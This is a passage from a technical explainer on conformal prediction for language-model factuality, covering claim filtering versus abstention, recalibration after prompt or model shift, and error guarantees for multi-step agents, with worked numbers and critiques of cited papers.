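This guarantee is about typical responses, which may be false. If a model says nine times that the capital of Australia is Sydney and once that it is Canberra, the correct response is the least typical and is removed first. Without any information about the truth, calibration cannot distinguish this case from one in which the nine responses are right.

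Pang and colleagues offer a second guarantee that concerns factuality, but it requires reference answers for the calibration questions. They measure how far each response is from a reference and find how strict the gate must be for the responses it keeps to be better than those it drops. After calibration, the gate can be used without reference answers. The guarantee is also relative, so the kept responses can be better than the discarded ones and still be mostly wrong. The theorem assumes that if a gate is strict enough, every stricter gate is too. This can fail when a stricter gate discards good responses.

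In experiments by Pang and colleagues, filtering reduced the typical distance from the references on all datasets, but the researchers had added artificial outliers to the responses, and these are easier to detect than ordinary errors. On one set of short factual questions, coverage of typical responses was 89% instead of the intended 95%, a shortfall they attribute to small pools of nearly identical responses.

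### Filtering or withholding?

The table compares filtering with the main forms of abstention.

| | Conformal filtering | Conformal abstention | Bound on selective risk | Selection from a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A shortened answer | The full answer or none | The full answer or none | The trusted part of a batch |
| What the guarantee limits | Chance that the output contains a false claim | Chance that a question gets a wrong answer | Share of wrong answers among those given | Expected share of wrong answers among those selected |
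| How it holds | On average over calibration sets | On average over calibration sets | With a chosen confidence for the cut-off in use | On average over calibration sets and batches |
| Labels needed | One for each claim in the calibration answers | One per calibration answer | One per answer given; at least 59 for 5% risk at 95% confidence | One per calibration answer, and more to train the scorer |
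| Suitable task | Long report | Short answer with a cheap fallback | Short answer that people act on, or an irreversible decision | Backlog of similar documents |

A short answer is usually right or wrong as a whole, so removing parts of it rarely helps. Short answers are also easy to label and to compare across several samples.

Withholding the whole answer is wasteful when the answer is a long report. If a report has 20 claims and each has an independent 2% chance of being false, only 67% of reports are free of errors. To bring the selective risk down to 10%, even a system with a perfect score would have to withhold 26% of the reports, most of which would contain one false claim and 19 true ones. A filter can keep much of that text if the remaining claims make sense without the deleted ones.

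Withholding makes more sense for an irreversible decision, such as whether to operate or to transfer money. Filtering may remove the one fact that weighed against acting, whereas a withheld answer can go to a person with the whole case. The operator also has to know how many cases that person will receive. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) covers the selective risk, the share of cases accepted and the benefit after the cost of referrals with one guarantee. But a selective risk of 5% still means one wrong decision in twenty, and stricter limits require many more answers to certify. At 95% confidence, a limit of 1% takes 299 answers without an error, and 0.1% takes 2,995.

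## What happens when the prompts or the model change after calibration?

A filter calibrated in January is still guaranteed to meet its target in June only if the new answers are exchangeable with the calibration answers. This requires the mix of prompts, the model that writes the answers, the splitter, the scoring rule, the judge's reference and the facts themselves to stay the same. But a provider may replace the model, users may start asking about a new tax law, or a prime minister may resign. The filter then keeps applying the old threshold, and its output looks the same as before even if the error rate has doubled. Methods that withhold whole answers depend on the same assumption.

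### A different mix of prompts

In the earlier example, the error rate was 5% on easy prompts and 30% on hard ones, or 10% overall with 80% easy prompts. If the mix changes to half and half, the overall rate becomes

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.175.

The error rate is now 17.5%, although the filter is unchanged and works as well as before on each kind of prompt. If instead 95% of the prompts are easy, the error rate falls to 6.25%, and the filter deletes more text than the target requires.

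Separate thresholds for each group solve this particular problem. If the error rate is at most 10% on easy prompts and at most 10% on hard ones, it is at most 10% for any mix of the two. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this with models that could answer or skip multiple-choice science questions. They calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix in which half were hard and only 17% easy. Qwen3-4B's error rate on the questions it answered exceeded the 10% target in 47% of 500 random trials with a single threshold, and in none with separate thresholds. The average error rate with the single threshold was 9.9%, so many of these violations must have been small. For Gemma-3-4B, whose scores ranked answers poorly, separate thresholds only reduced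 the violations from 15% of trials to 11%.

Salem and colleagues had measured difficulty by the model's own confidence, which the threshold also acts on, so the test might have exaggerated the effect. When they repeated it using another model's confidence to measure difficulty, the single threshold failed in 31% to 39% of trials and the separate group thresholds failed in 2% to 7%. However, group thresholds protect only against changes in the size of the groups. If the hard questions become harder, the threshold for that group is out of date too.

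### The same model with different settings

A model's behavior can change without retraining. Operators often store a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory (quantization) or adjust the sampling temperature. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measured how such changes affect prediction sets, using eight small models, four datasets of multiple-choice and classification tasks, and 12 combinations of quantization and temperature.

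The largest effect was on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, when the models ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. Coverage was 90.2% when calibration used the same settings. When calibration used one of the other 11 combinations of settings, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8%. The questions and the trained models were the same throughout.

For example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each option's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If the threshold calibrated at temperature 1 admits every option with a probability of at least 0.25, the second option drops out of the set at temperature 0.5, even though the model still ranks the options in the same order.

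On other datasets the loss was much smaller, and some mismatches produced coverage above the target, so a fixed safety margin would not fit every case. An operator who doesn't know which settings will be used can calibrate under each one and take the largest threshold. In these tests, that restored coverage for nearly every model and dataset but made the sets larger. Doula and Mühlhäuser did not study claims, but scoring claims by frequency probably has a similar weakness. At a lower temperature, repeated answers vary less, so an invented detail recurs more often and gets a higher score.

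### A general limit on the loss of coverage

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit on how much coverage the standard method can lose, whatever the reason:

loss of coverage ≤ (d₁ + … + dₙ) / (n+1).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distributions of all n+1 scores before and after the new example is swapped with calibration example i. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With exchangeable data every dᵢ is 0, which recovers the original guarantee. For independent examples, dᵢ is at most 2d − d², where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of example i and the new example.

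In the easy and hard example, the share of hard prompts rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so d is 0.3 if the prompts within each group stay the same. The bound then allows a loss of 51 percentage points, but the actual loss is 7.5. In this simple case, a direct argument limits the loss to 30 points, because the threshold does not depend on the new prompt and no event can change in probability by more than d. The actual loss is smaller still because the error rate is only 25 points higher on hard prompts than on easy ones, and 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075.

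With real prompts, nobody knows the distance d. Two collections of prompts may not share a single text, and a good classifier could usually tell January's prompts from June's by their names, dates and wording. The distance is then close to 1 and the bound is useless, even though most of these differences don't affect whether the answers are true. Barber and colleagues point out that the bound also holds for the distance between scores, which is typically much smaller because each example contributes only one number. In conformal filtering, that number is the answer's safe threshold. But computing safe thresholds for new answers requires truth labels, and an operator with enough labels can recalibrate instead.

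Even if we knew the distance, we could not tell whether the filter has become too lenient or too strict. Barber and colleagues note that this cannot be determined in advance without further assumptions.

One remedy for gradual drift is to give older calibration examples less weight. The latest might count 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on. These weights add up to at most 99, so the filter behaves roughly as if it had at most 99 calibration examples, however many the operator has stored. If the data turn out to be exchangeable, weights fixed in advance do not reduce coverage. The operator has to keep labeling new answers.

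### Borrowed thresholds and planted errors

Chen and colleagues tested what happens to conformal filtering when the calibration answers do not match the new ones. They computed thresholds from the 50 GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had labeled by hand, then applied them to answers from three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-360M. For comparison, they also calibrated on 50 answers from the model being tested.

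With the GPT-4 thresholds, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers without a false claim could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict. The drop was large on mathematics problems. Some scorers based on entailment models stayed on target but deleted many more true claims. Those scorers behaved differently with the other two models, so they can't be relied on to stay on target.

More than the model changed in this test. GPT-4 had written its answers without the reference documents that the newer models received, and people had labeled its claims, whereas GPT-5-nano was the judge in the rest of the study. The results therefore can't show how much of the loss came from the change of model, but they do show that taking a threshold from a published dataset is risky.

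Chen and colleagues then kept the model fixed and replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with plausible false ones. A language model wrote the replacements and had to confirm that it might have made each mistake itself. Factuality dropped sharply as the replacement rate rose. Even the 10% rate adds an error to an answer with ten true claims, and the scorers often failed to recognize such errors. Very strict targets could bring factuality back up, but the filter then deleted far more true claims.

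The natural response is to plant errors in the calibration answers too. With 25% planted errors in the test answers, calibrating with only 10% left factuality far below the target. Calibrating with enough planted errors restored it. The theorem guarantees this when the two rates match, because the calibration and test answers are then exchangeable again. But many more outputs were empty, probably because the threshold had to rise above the scores of the convincing false claims. The planted errors imitated ordinary hallucinations, and false claims designed to fool a particular scorer could presumably do more damage.

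### Reweighting the calibration answers

If only the prompts have changed, an operator can correct the threshold without new labels. The standard method assumes covariate shift, where the distribution of prompts and answers changes but the probability that a given answer to a given prompt is true stays the same. Ryan Tibshirani and co-authors adapted conformal prediction to this case in 2019.

Let p(z) be the probability of a prompt and answer z during calibration and q(z) its probability now. Their quotient is the density ratio,

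r(z) = q(z) / p(z).

In the move from 80/20 to half and half, the ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for easy prompts and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for hard ones, so each hard calibration answer should count four times as much as an easy one. The new threshold q̂ is a weighted quantile, the lowest value for which

(total weight of calibration answers with safe thresholds up to q̂) / (r₁ + … + rₙ + rₙ₊₁) ≥ 1−α.

The new answer's weight, rₙ₊₁, appears only in the denominator, because its safe threshold is unknown and might be arbitrarily high. If all weights are 1, the rule is the same as the ordinary one.

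The nine calibration answers in the earlier example had safe thresholds from 0.20 to 0.95, and the ordinary threshold at α = 0.2 was 0.80. Suppose the two highest, 0.80 and 0.95, came from hard prompts and have a weight of 2.5 each, while the other seven came from easy prompts and have a weight of 0.625 each. If the new prompt is easy, the total weight, including the new prompt's, is 10. The answers up to 0.80 account for 6.875 of this, or 69%, which is less than the required 80%, so the threshold rises to 0.95. If the new prompt is hard, the total is 11.875 and all nine calibration answers account for only 79% of it, so the threshold is infinite and the filter deletes everything.

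This procedure restores the guarantee for the new mix if the ratios are correct, but it uses the data less efficiently. A common measure of the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 1,000 calibration answers in the 80/20 mix, it is 640, and it can fall to a handful if a few answers have most of the weight. Reweighting also can't help when users ask about a drug that no calibration prompt resembles, because the ratio is infinite and there are no relevant calibration answers to reweight.

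The operator has to estimate the ratio, which is infeasible to do directly from raw text. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore converts each prompt into an embedding and trains a classifier to tell new prompts from calibration prompts. If there are equal numbers of both and the classifier gives a prompt an 80% chance of being new, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Embeddings typically have several hundred dimensions, so the estimated ratios become very uneven after a large shift. The method reduces the influence of extreme ratios to keep the prediction set from growing to include every answer.

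Reweighting with estimated ratios also carries a risk when the data have not shifted. Barber and colleagues observe that the ordinary method would then be exactly valid, while the reweighted method has no guarantee unless its ratios are accurate.

Weighting the calibration data by prompt or answer assumes that the truth of a claim stays the same after calibration. This assumption fails for questions whose answers change over time, such as who holds an office or what a drug costs. The prompt and the model's answer can be identical to those in the calibration set even though the claim has since become false, so no such weighting can detect the change.

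### Following a moving mix with CoFact

A ratio estimated only once will go out of date. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates it with every new prompt. The method models the ratio as an exponential function of a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer. It keeps several estimates of these weights and restarts them at different intervals (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), so some follow recent prompts closely while others draw on a longer history. It combines the estimates according to their past performance. The updates use only unlabeled prompts and answers, so nobody has to check whether the new answers are true.

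The guarantee concerns the average error over a stream of T prompts. With high probability,

|average error − α| ≤ C · ( max{(V/T)^(2/3), T^(−1/2)} + n^(−1/2) ),

where n is the number of calibration answers, C stands for constants and logarithmic factors, and V is the total change in the mix, summed from each prompt to the next. The theorem states the exponent as 2/3, but the proof in the appendix supports only 1/3. The difference matters. If V/T is 0.001, the term is 0.01 with the stated exponent and 0.1 with the proved one, before multiplying by C.

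With either exponent, the bound shrinks to zero only if the average change per prompt does. If users' interests shift by the same amount every week, V grows in proportion to T and the bound does not shrink, however long the system runs. The theorem also assumes that the true ratio has the exponential form and never exceeds a fixed limit. It covers only the average over the whole period, so a bad month can still follow a good one, a limitation that Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

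They tested the method on the medical questions and biographies that Cherian and colleagues had used. They used half of each dataset for calibration and drew 2,000 prompts one at a time from the other half. The mix of prompts shifted over time toward questions with longer answers or people with less popular Wikipedia pages. The target was 90%. The table shows the results for a steady shift, and three other patterns gave similar results.

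| Method | Medical questions: answers without a false claim / claims kept | Biographies: answers without a false claim / claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard filter | 81.1% / 91.2% | 88.4% / 78.0% |
| Conditional calibration | 94.0% / 38.9% | 72.4% / 91.0% |
| CoFact | 89.5% / 71.5% | 89.6% / 74.8% |

CoFact was close to the target on both datasets. On the biographies, however, the standard filter had lost less than two points because of the shift, so CoFact had little to correct.

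Conditional calibration's 72% coverage on biographies is much lower than one would expect. Its guarantee extends to any new mix of prompts whose density ratio is one of the functions in its regression, and those functions included powers of page views, the quantity that drove the shift. The settings probably did not suit the task. The standard filter's retention on medical questions is also hard to reconcile with earlier work, since Cherian and colleagues kept only 24% to 39% of the claims at the same target. CoFact's distance from the target is therefore better evidence of its performance than its lead over the other methods.

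Hu and colleagues also compared CoFact with a single reweighting based on all 2,000 test prompts, which a real operator would not have in advance. On the medical questions, the single reweighting gave 84.9% factuality and kept 85.6% of the claims. Even when the mix changed once and then stayed fixed, it fell short at 85.9% factuality, while CoFact reached 90.4%. An estimate from all the prompts should be at least as good as one that starts with none, so part of CoFact's advantage may come from errors in its weights that happen to make the filter stricter.

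The most realistic test used WildChat+, 1,450 prompts that Hu and colleagues selected from logs of real ChatGPT conversations. They calibrated on the earlier half and tested on the later half. The standard filter and conditional calibration were below the 90% target most of the time. CoFact also fell short for the first 50 prompts, when it had little data to adapt to, and came close to the target only after about 150. The exact timing is uncertain because the curves average over windows of about 100 prompts, for which chance alone produces a standard deviation of 3 points in a single run. A sudden change later could well cause a similar delay, during which users would get a weaker filter than the stated target suggests.

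### Methods that learn from feedback

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how the data change, but someone has to check each answer after the filter has released it. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced the method in 2021. It replaces α with a working error rate αₜ and adjusts it after every answer:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the filtered answer contained a false claim and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, an error lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and a correct answer raises it by 0.0005, so the two balance when one answer in ten is wrong. Adding up the changes over T answers gives

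average error = α + (α₁ − α_(T+1)) / (γT).

If the working rate drops below zero, the filter deletes everything from the next answer, which then counts as correct, and the rate rises again. The rate can therefore never fall more than one step below zero, which limits how far the average error can exceed α. Starting from α₁ = 0.1 with γ = 0.005, the excess after 2,000 answers is at most about one percentage point, however the prompts, the model or the facts change. As with CoFact, the bound applies to the average over time, so a filter that alternated between deleting everything and deleting nothing could also satisfy it.

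Hu and colleagues gave this method the true labels and compared it with CoFact. With γ = 0.001, it reached 90.9% on the medical questions and kept 64% of the claims, somewhat less than CoFact kept without any feedback. With γ = 0.01, it reached 98.6% but kept only 13%. They conclude that the step size needs careful tuning, but the result for γ = 0.01 does not fit the formula. Over 2,000 answers, an average error of 1.4% would have raised the working rate from 0.1 to about 1.8, and the filter should delete nothing once the rate reaches 1. Their implementation probably differed from the published rule.

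Feedback is also expensive. Niwa and colleagues reported that careful checking cost about $85 per answer, so checking 2,000 answers would cost about $170,000. Cheaper, less reliable labels could be used instead. Hu and colleagues tried a variant designed for noisy labels, with 5% of the labels flipped at random. The variant reached 89.3% on the medical questions but kept only 34% of the claims, and it requires knowing how often the labels are wrong.

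### Scores from inside the model

The methods above adjust the threshold, but one could instead look for a score that remains informative when the topic changes. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) compute such a score from the model's internal layers. For each layer, they measure how much seeing the question raises the probability of the answer's words, and they add up the differences. The final score gives equal weight to the rescaled sum and to how often the answer recurs among sampled responses.

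Wang and colleagues calibrated their new score on one subject of MMLU-Pro and tested it on another. Averaged over five open models, its prediction sets missed the correct answer 11.9% of the time and contained 1.80 options, compared with 14.4% and 2.17 options for an earlier conformal method. When the subject did not change, the new score missed 8.7%, against a target of 10%. It therefore seems to reduce the damage from a change of subject rather than prevent it, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that it restores the guarantee.

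The experiments covered sets of answers to questions, so it is unclear whether the score would help with claims in longer texts. The score also requires access to the model's hidden states, which users of commercial models usually lack. Not every internal signal is informative, and the hidden-state score that Atabuzzaman and colleagues tried on image descriptions performed close to chance.

### What calls for recalibration

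Reweighting for covariate shift can fail when the model changes, even though the truth of a sentence doesn't depend on which model wrote it. The estimated ratio relies on features such as the length of an answer and the average probability of its words. Two models can write equally long and equally confident answers with very different error rates, and reweighting by these features would not correct for the difference. The safe course is to recalibrate on the new model's answers.

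Even a new instruction to the same model can require recalibration. When Salem and colleagues switched to a prompt that asked for reasoning, the error rate rose to 20.3%, against a target of 10%. Recalibrating brought it down to 6.7%.

| What has changed | Repair | New truth labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of known groups of prompts | Separate thresholds or reweighting | No |
| Gradual drift among familiar kinds of prompts | Reweighting with regular updates | No |
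| A topic absent from the calibration set | Add prompts on that topic and recalibrate | Yes |
| The scoring rule or its settings | Rescore the old claims and recompute the threshold | No |
| The model, its instructions or its sampling settings | Recalibrate on new answers | Yes |
| The splitter | Split the calibration answers again and recalibrate | Yes |
| The facts, the reference or the judge | Relabel the claims affected | Yes |

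Changing the scoring rule takes the least work of the technical changes, because the old claims and their labels remain valid. However, the operator must not have chosen the new rule for its results on those same answers. If the model changes, the operator can reuse the prompts and references, but someone has to label the claims in the new answers.

Some changes happen without the operator's knowledge, for example when a provider updates a model without renaming it. Comparing the distribution of claim scores from week to week takes little effort and will catch some of these changes, but it can't detect facts that have gone out of date. People can catch those by checking a random sample of current answers. Suppose they check 100 filtered answers and the operator recalibrates if 16 or more contain a false claim. If the true error rate is still 10%, this raises a false alarm about 4% of the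 time. If it has risen to 17.5%, as in the half-and-half mix, the check detects the change about 70% of the time.

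## What can be guaranteed for an agent that acts over many steps?

An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending email, and uses the result of each to choose the next. Suppose an agent takes twenty steps, and a calibrated filter keeps the output of each step free of false claims with probability 95%. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all twenty outputs are free of false claims is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

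Without independence between steps, there is no guarantee for the whole task. The union bound limits the chance of at least one error to the sum of the chances at each step, which is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the bound is uninformative. The worst case occurs if every run contains exactly one error, equally likely to fall at any of the twenty steps. Each step is then correct in 95% of runs, but no run is correct throughout. At the other extreme, all the errors could fall in the same 5% of runs, and the other 95% would contain none.

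### Dividing the error rate among the steps

Where an agent lies between these extremes depends on how its errors are correlated. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey with some experiments of its own, give the formula for two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ:

P(both correct) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

If two steps each have a 95% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 90.25% if they are independent and 95% if they always succeed or fail together. Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps for two models on simulated household tasks. A step was more likely to succeed if all earlier ones had, so multiplying the steps' success rates understated the share of runs still free of errors. The figure of 36% may therefore be too pessimistic for many agents, but an operator can't rely on that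 when giving a guarantee.

Measuring the correlation between every pair of steps is also not enough to determine the probability that every step succeeds, as Li (2026) proves in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*. Suppose three steps each fail half of the time and the failures of any two are independent. All three steps succeed in 25% of runs if the number of failures in a run is always even, but in no runs if it is always odd.

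The simplest valid repair is a Bonferroni correction across the steps. If α = 0.05 for a whole run of twenty steps, each step gets α = 0.0025. At that per-step level, the condition n ≥ 1/α − 1 requires at least 399 calibration runs. The same runs can serve all twenty steps, because the union bound allows any dependence between steps, but someone still has to label 399 × 20 = 7,980 outputs.

Li also gives a version in which the success probabilities do multiply, provided that each step's guarantee holds among the runs with no earlier error. Each step may then fail with probability 1 − 0.95^(1/20) = 0.00256, which lowers the minimum number of runs only from 399 to 390. These 390 runs must have no earlier error, and Lin and colleagues point out that such runs become rare as tasks get longer. If 5% of the remaining error-free runs have an error at each step, 38 of 100 reach step 20 without one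 and eight reach step 50.

### Treating the whole run as one example

The rank argument requires exchangeable examples, and an example can be an agent's whole run instead of a single answer. If the tasks come from one source and the agent starts each one afresh, the runs are exchangeable even if the steps within a run depend strongly on one another. The operator can therefore reduce each run to one number, the highest safe threshold among its steps. A run whose steps have safe thresholds of 0.40, 0.85 and 0.30 gets 0.85, because applying any cut-off of 0.85 or higher to all three outputs removes every false claim.

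Applying the usual formula to these numbers gives a threshold at which the filtered outputs of a new run contain a false claim with probability at most α. At α = 0.05, the minimum number of runs needed falls from 399 to 19. With 399 runs, the threshold would be the 380th smallest number, so it would no longer depend on the single worst run.

Li describes an existing method called PASC, which calibrates prediction sets on the highest score across all stages of a system. PASC needs every stage's scores on the same calibration runs. Li recommends PASC where those scores are available and studies systems where they are not, for instance because different vendors supply the stages.

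Li's test first classifies network traffic, then identifies the type of attack. With the error rate divided between the two stages, both prediction sets contained the correct label 92.7% of the time on average, against a target of 90%. Checking the failure rate of whole runs directly gave a limit 13.7% tighter than the union bound when the sample was large enough, but a worse one when it was smaller. The test covered only labels for network traffic, not the truth of statements.

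Run-level calibration gets only one number from each run, no matter how many outputs someone had to check. If each of twenty steps produces five claims, a run contains 100 claims and costs $750 to label at the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues reported. The minimum of 19 runs would cost about $14,000, and 500 runs would cost $375,000. With a single threshold, one step with badly ranked claims also raises the cut-off for all the others.

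Labeling only the final result takes much less work than labeling every step. The guarantee then covers only that result, which may be correct even if the agent relied on false claims to reach it.

### Feedback, new situations and retries

The steps of a run are not exchangeable because each step's input depends on earlier outputs. For example, a research agent that confuses two companies at step 2 may spend the next 18 steps on the wrong one. A hundred runs of twenty steps therefore count as 100 examples rather than 2,000. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, a position paper without experiments, Xie (2026) argues that this dependence is why the unit of analysis should be the whole interaction, including the prompts, the responses and any feedback from users or tools.

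Filtering during the run adds to the dependence. If the filter deletes a claim at step 2, the agent never reads it and may take a different path, so unfiltered runs do not show what would have happened. The calculation that uses the highest safe threshold is valid only if the filtering happens after the run ends. Otherwise the operator has to rerun every calibration task at each candidate threshold and label the results. The error rate may not fall steadily as the threshold rises, because a stricter filter can lead the agent to take a worse path.

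The agent's choices also determine which situations it encounters. If an operator calibrates on runs in which the agent read only official websites, and a new version starts following links to forums, the new runs contain different kinds of evidence. The calibration runs then no longer represent the new runs, even though users' questions have not changed. Weighting the calibration data can correct for this only if the old runs include some of the new behavior.

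Retrying causes a different problem, because the agent keeps whichever output passes the filter. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a question, so every attempt is false, and the filter lets 5% of these attempts through. If the agent retries after each rejection, for up to ten attempts in total, a false answer gets through with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%, assuming the attempts are independent. Retries can also help, since an agent that repeats a failed search may still complete its task. But the guarantee from a threshold calibrated on first attempts doesn't apply to the attempt that finally passes.

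The remedy is to calibrate the procedure with its retries included. *Conf-Gen* (2026) does this for WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites. The agent makes independent attempts until a score from a language model is high enough, and the method guarantees how often at least one attempt completes the task. A single attempt succeeded about 60% of the time. The method guaranteed a success rate above 65% with fewer than two attempts on average, and nearly 80% with more attempts. A language model judged success. Because the guarantee covers only task completion, an agent could meet it while making false statements.

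### False claims that the agent has acted on

When the filter deletes a false sentence from a report, the reader never sees it. But if an agent misread a model number and therefore ordered the wrong spare part, deleting the number from its report does not cancel the order. The report may then contain no false claims and count as a success, even though the agent ordered the wrong part.

The seriousness of such an error depends on whether someone can reverse it. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong person, and use a quantity called the intervention advantage:

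A = E[utility if someone intervenes now] − E[utility if the agent continues].

A guarantee on the error rate doesn't account for how much time each mistake wastes. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of opening the wrong file and a 10% chance of sending an email to the wrong person, and checking either action first takes one minute. If opening the wrong file wastes two minutes, the check saves only 0.2 minutes on average and isn't worthwhile. If the misdirected email causes five hours of work, the check saves 30 minutes on average.

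One way to prevent errors from taking effect is to stop the agent at the first action whose confidence score is at or below a cut-off, and hand the task to a person. This adapts the method Cheung and colleagues used to keep the opening steps of a mathematical solution. Stopping doesn't alter the earlier steps, so the operator can calibrate on recorded runs, preferably from a test environment where mistakes do no harm. With 99 such runs and α = 0.05, the operator chooses the lowest cut-off at which no more than four runs contain an action based on a false claim before the stopping point. The chance that a new run takes such an action is then at most 5%. But long runs often stop early. If each action has a 2% chance of triggering a stop, about a third of twenty-step runs will not finish.

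*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) locates errors after they happen. Its method returns an unbroken stretch of the run that contains the decisive error with probability at least 1−α, so that the operator can return the agent to an earlier state. Going back to that state can restore a file, but it can't undo actions like sending an email. The *Conf-Gen* paper suggests running all attempts in a simulation first, so that an agent booking a hotel makes its mistakes before it pays for anything.

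### Answers built on several searches

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* applies claim filtering to a simple agent that searches up to three times before it answers. Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-4o-mini rewrites the query after each search in light of what it has found, then writes an answer from all the documents. A claim gets a high score if some document resembles both the question and the claim:

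score(c) = max over documents d of sim(question, d) × sim(c, d),

where sim is the similarity of two embeddings, and negative scores count as zero. The guarantee covers the final filtered answer. Each question contributes one number to the calibration, so dependence between the searches does no harm, but the intermediate queries have no guarantee of their own.

The experiments used 60 questions from each of three datasets, 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and results were averaged over 100 random splits. Before filtering, between 56% and 76% of answers contained only supported claims. After filtering with a 95% target, between 95.8% and 97.2% did. By the rank argument, the expected figure with 30 calibration answers is 30/31, or 96.8%. The table shows how much text remained after filtering.

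| Model and dataset, 95% target | Answers not empty | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with only supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HotpotQA | 22.0% | 8.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 31.9% | 14.9% | 92.6% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 51.4% | 28.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

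For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of non-empty answers from 65% to 10%, while the share of those answers with only supported claims barely changed, from 70% to 72%. The score evidently did not separate supported claims from unsupported ones, so the filter met its target mainly by emptying answers. Multiple searches may not be the cause of this poor separation, because the results were similar when Llama answered the HotpotQA questions after a single search. The filter then kept 11.1% of the claims and left 21.0% of the answers non-empty.

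This result concerns factuality, but the same model wrote the answers and labeled their claims, which is a weakness. The agent only searches and writes, and three searches are few compared with the number of steps in many agents' tasks.

### Limiting how far an agent departs from tested behavior

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address the shift that an agent causes by changing its own behavior. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The operator has a safe policy π₀, whose risk is acceptable, and a new policy π₁ that should perform better but is untested. The method combines them into

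π_β(a | x) ∝ min( π₁(a | x), β · π₀(a | x) ),

where a is an action, x is the situation, and β limits how far the new policy can raise the weight of any action. Suppose the safe policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the new one gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With β = 2, the minimums are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which rescale to 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33. The third action becomes more common than under the safe policy but much less common than the new policy would make it. A very small β gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

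To choose β, the method reweights the losses recorded under earlier policies, much as the methods for changing prompts reweight calibration answers. The operator does not have to estimate the ratios from text, because the agent's own probabilities supply them. The search starts at the smallest β and stops before the first value at which the weighted average loss, with a worst-case allowance for the next action, exceeds α. The expected loss of the next action is then at most

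α + max(α, B−α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration example were different. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 14.5%.

The theorem requires exact weights, which require too much computation, so the experiments use approximations. The theorem also assumes that the distribution of situations is stable, so it only partly covers an agent whose actions determine which situations come next. The limit applies to one round at a time, so an agent with a 5% risk per action could still average one violation per twenty actions.

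Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on tasks unrelated to factuality. In one, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic version of molecular design, and the loss was 1 if a sequence was infeasible. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals became infeasible. Moderate control, with α above 0.6, slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. Tolerating a 60% failure rate is reasonable when a failure wastes one trial, but not when it harms a patient.

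Their factuality experiment uses a related method that adjusts a claim filter instead of a policy. On the medical answers from Cherian and colleagues, the average share of retained claims that were false stayed at or below the target, and the method retained at least as many true claims as two older methods. The theorem for this method assumes a loss that changes smoothly with the threshold, but the share of false claims jumps whenever the filter deletes a claim. The result is therefore better read as an experimental finding than as a consequence of the theorem.

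### Agents that debate

Agents that discuss a question can all agree on a wrong answer even if none of them is dishonest, so their agreement is not a safe reason to stop. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro for four rounds. The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 of 4,158 questions, and they ended up unanimously choosing a wrong answer on 23.9% of those.

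Wang and colleagues average the agents' stated probabilities for each option and compute an ordinary prediction set. If the set contains one option, the system acts on it, and if it contains several, a person decides. At a round chosen in advance, the set is guaranteed to contain the correct option with probability at least 1−α. With a 95% target, coverage ranged from 93.0% to 97.6% across all datasets and rounds.

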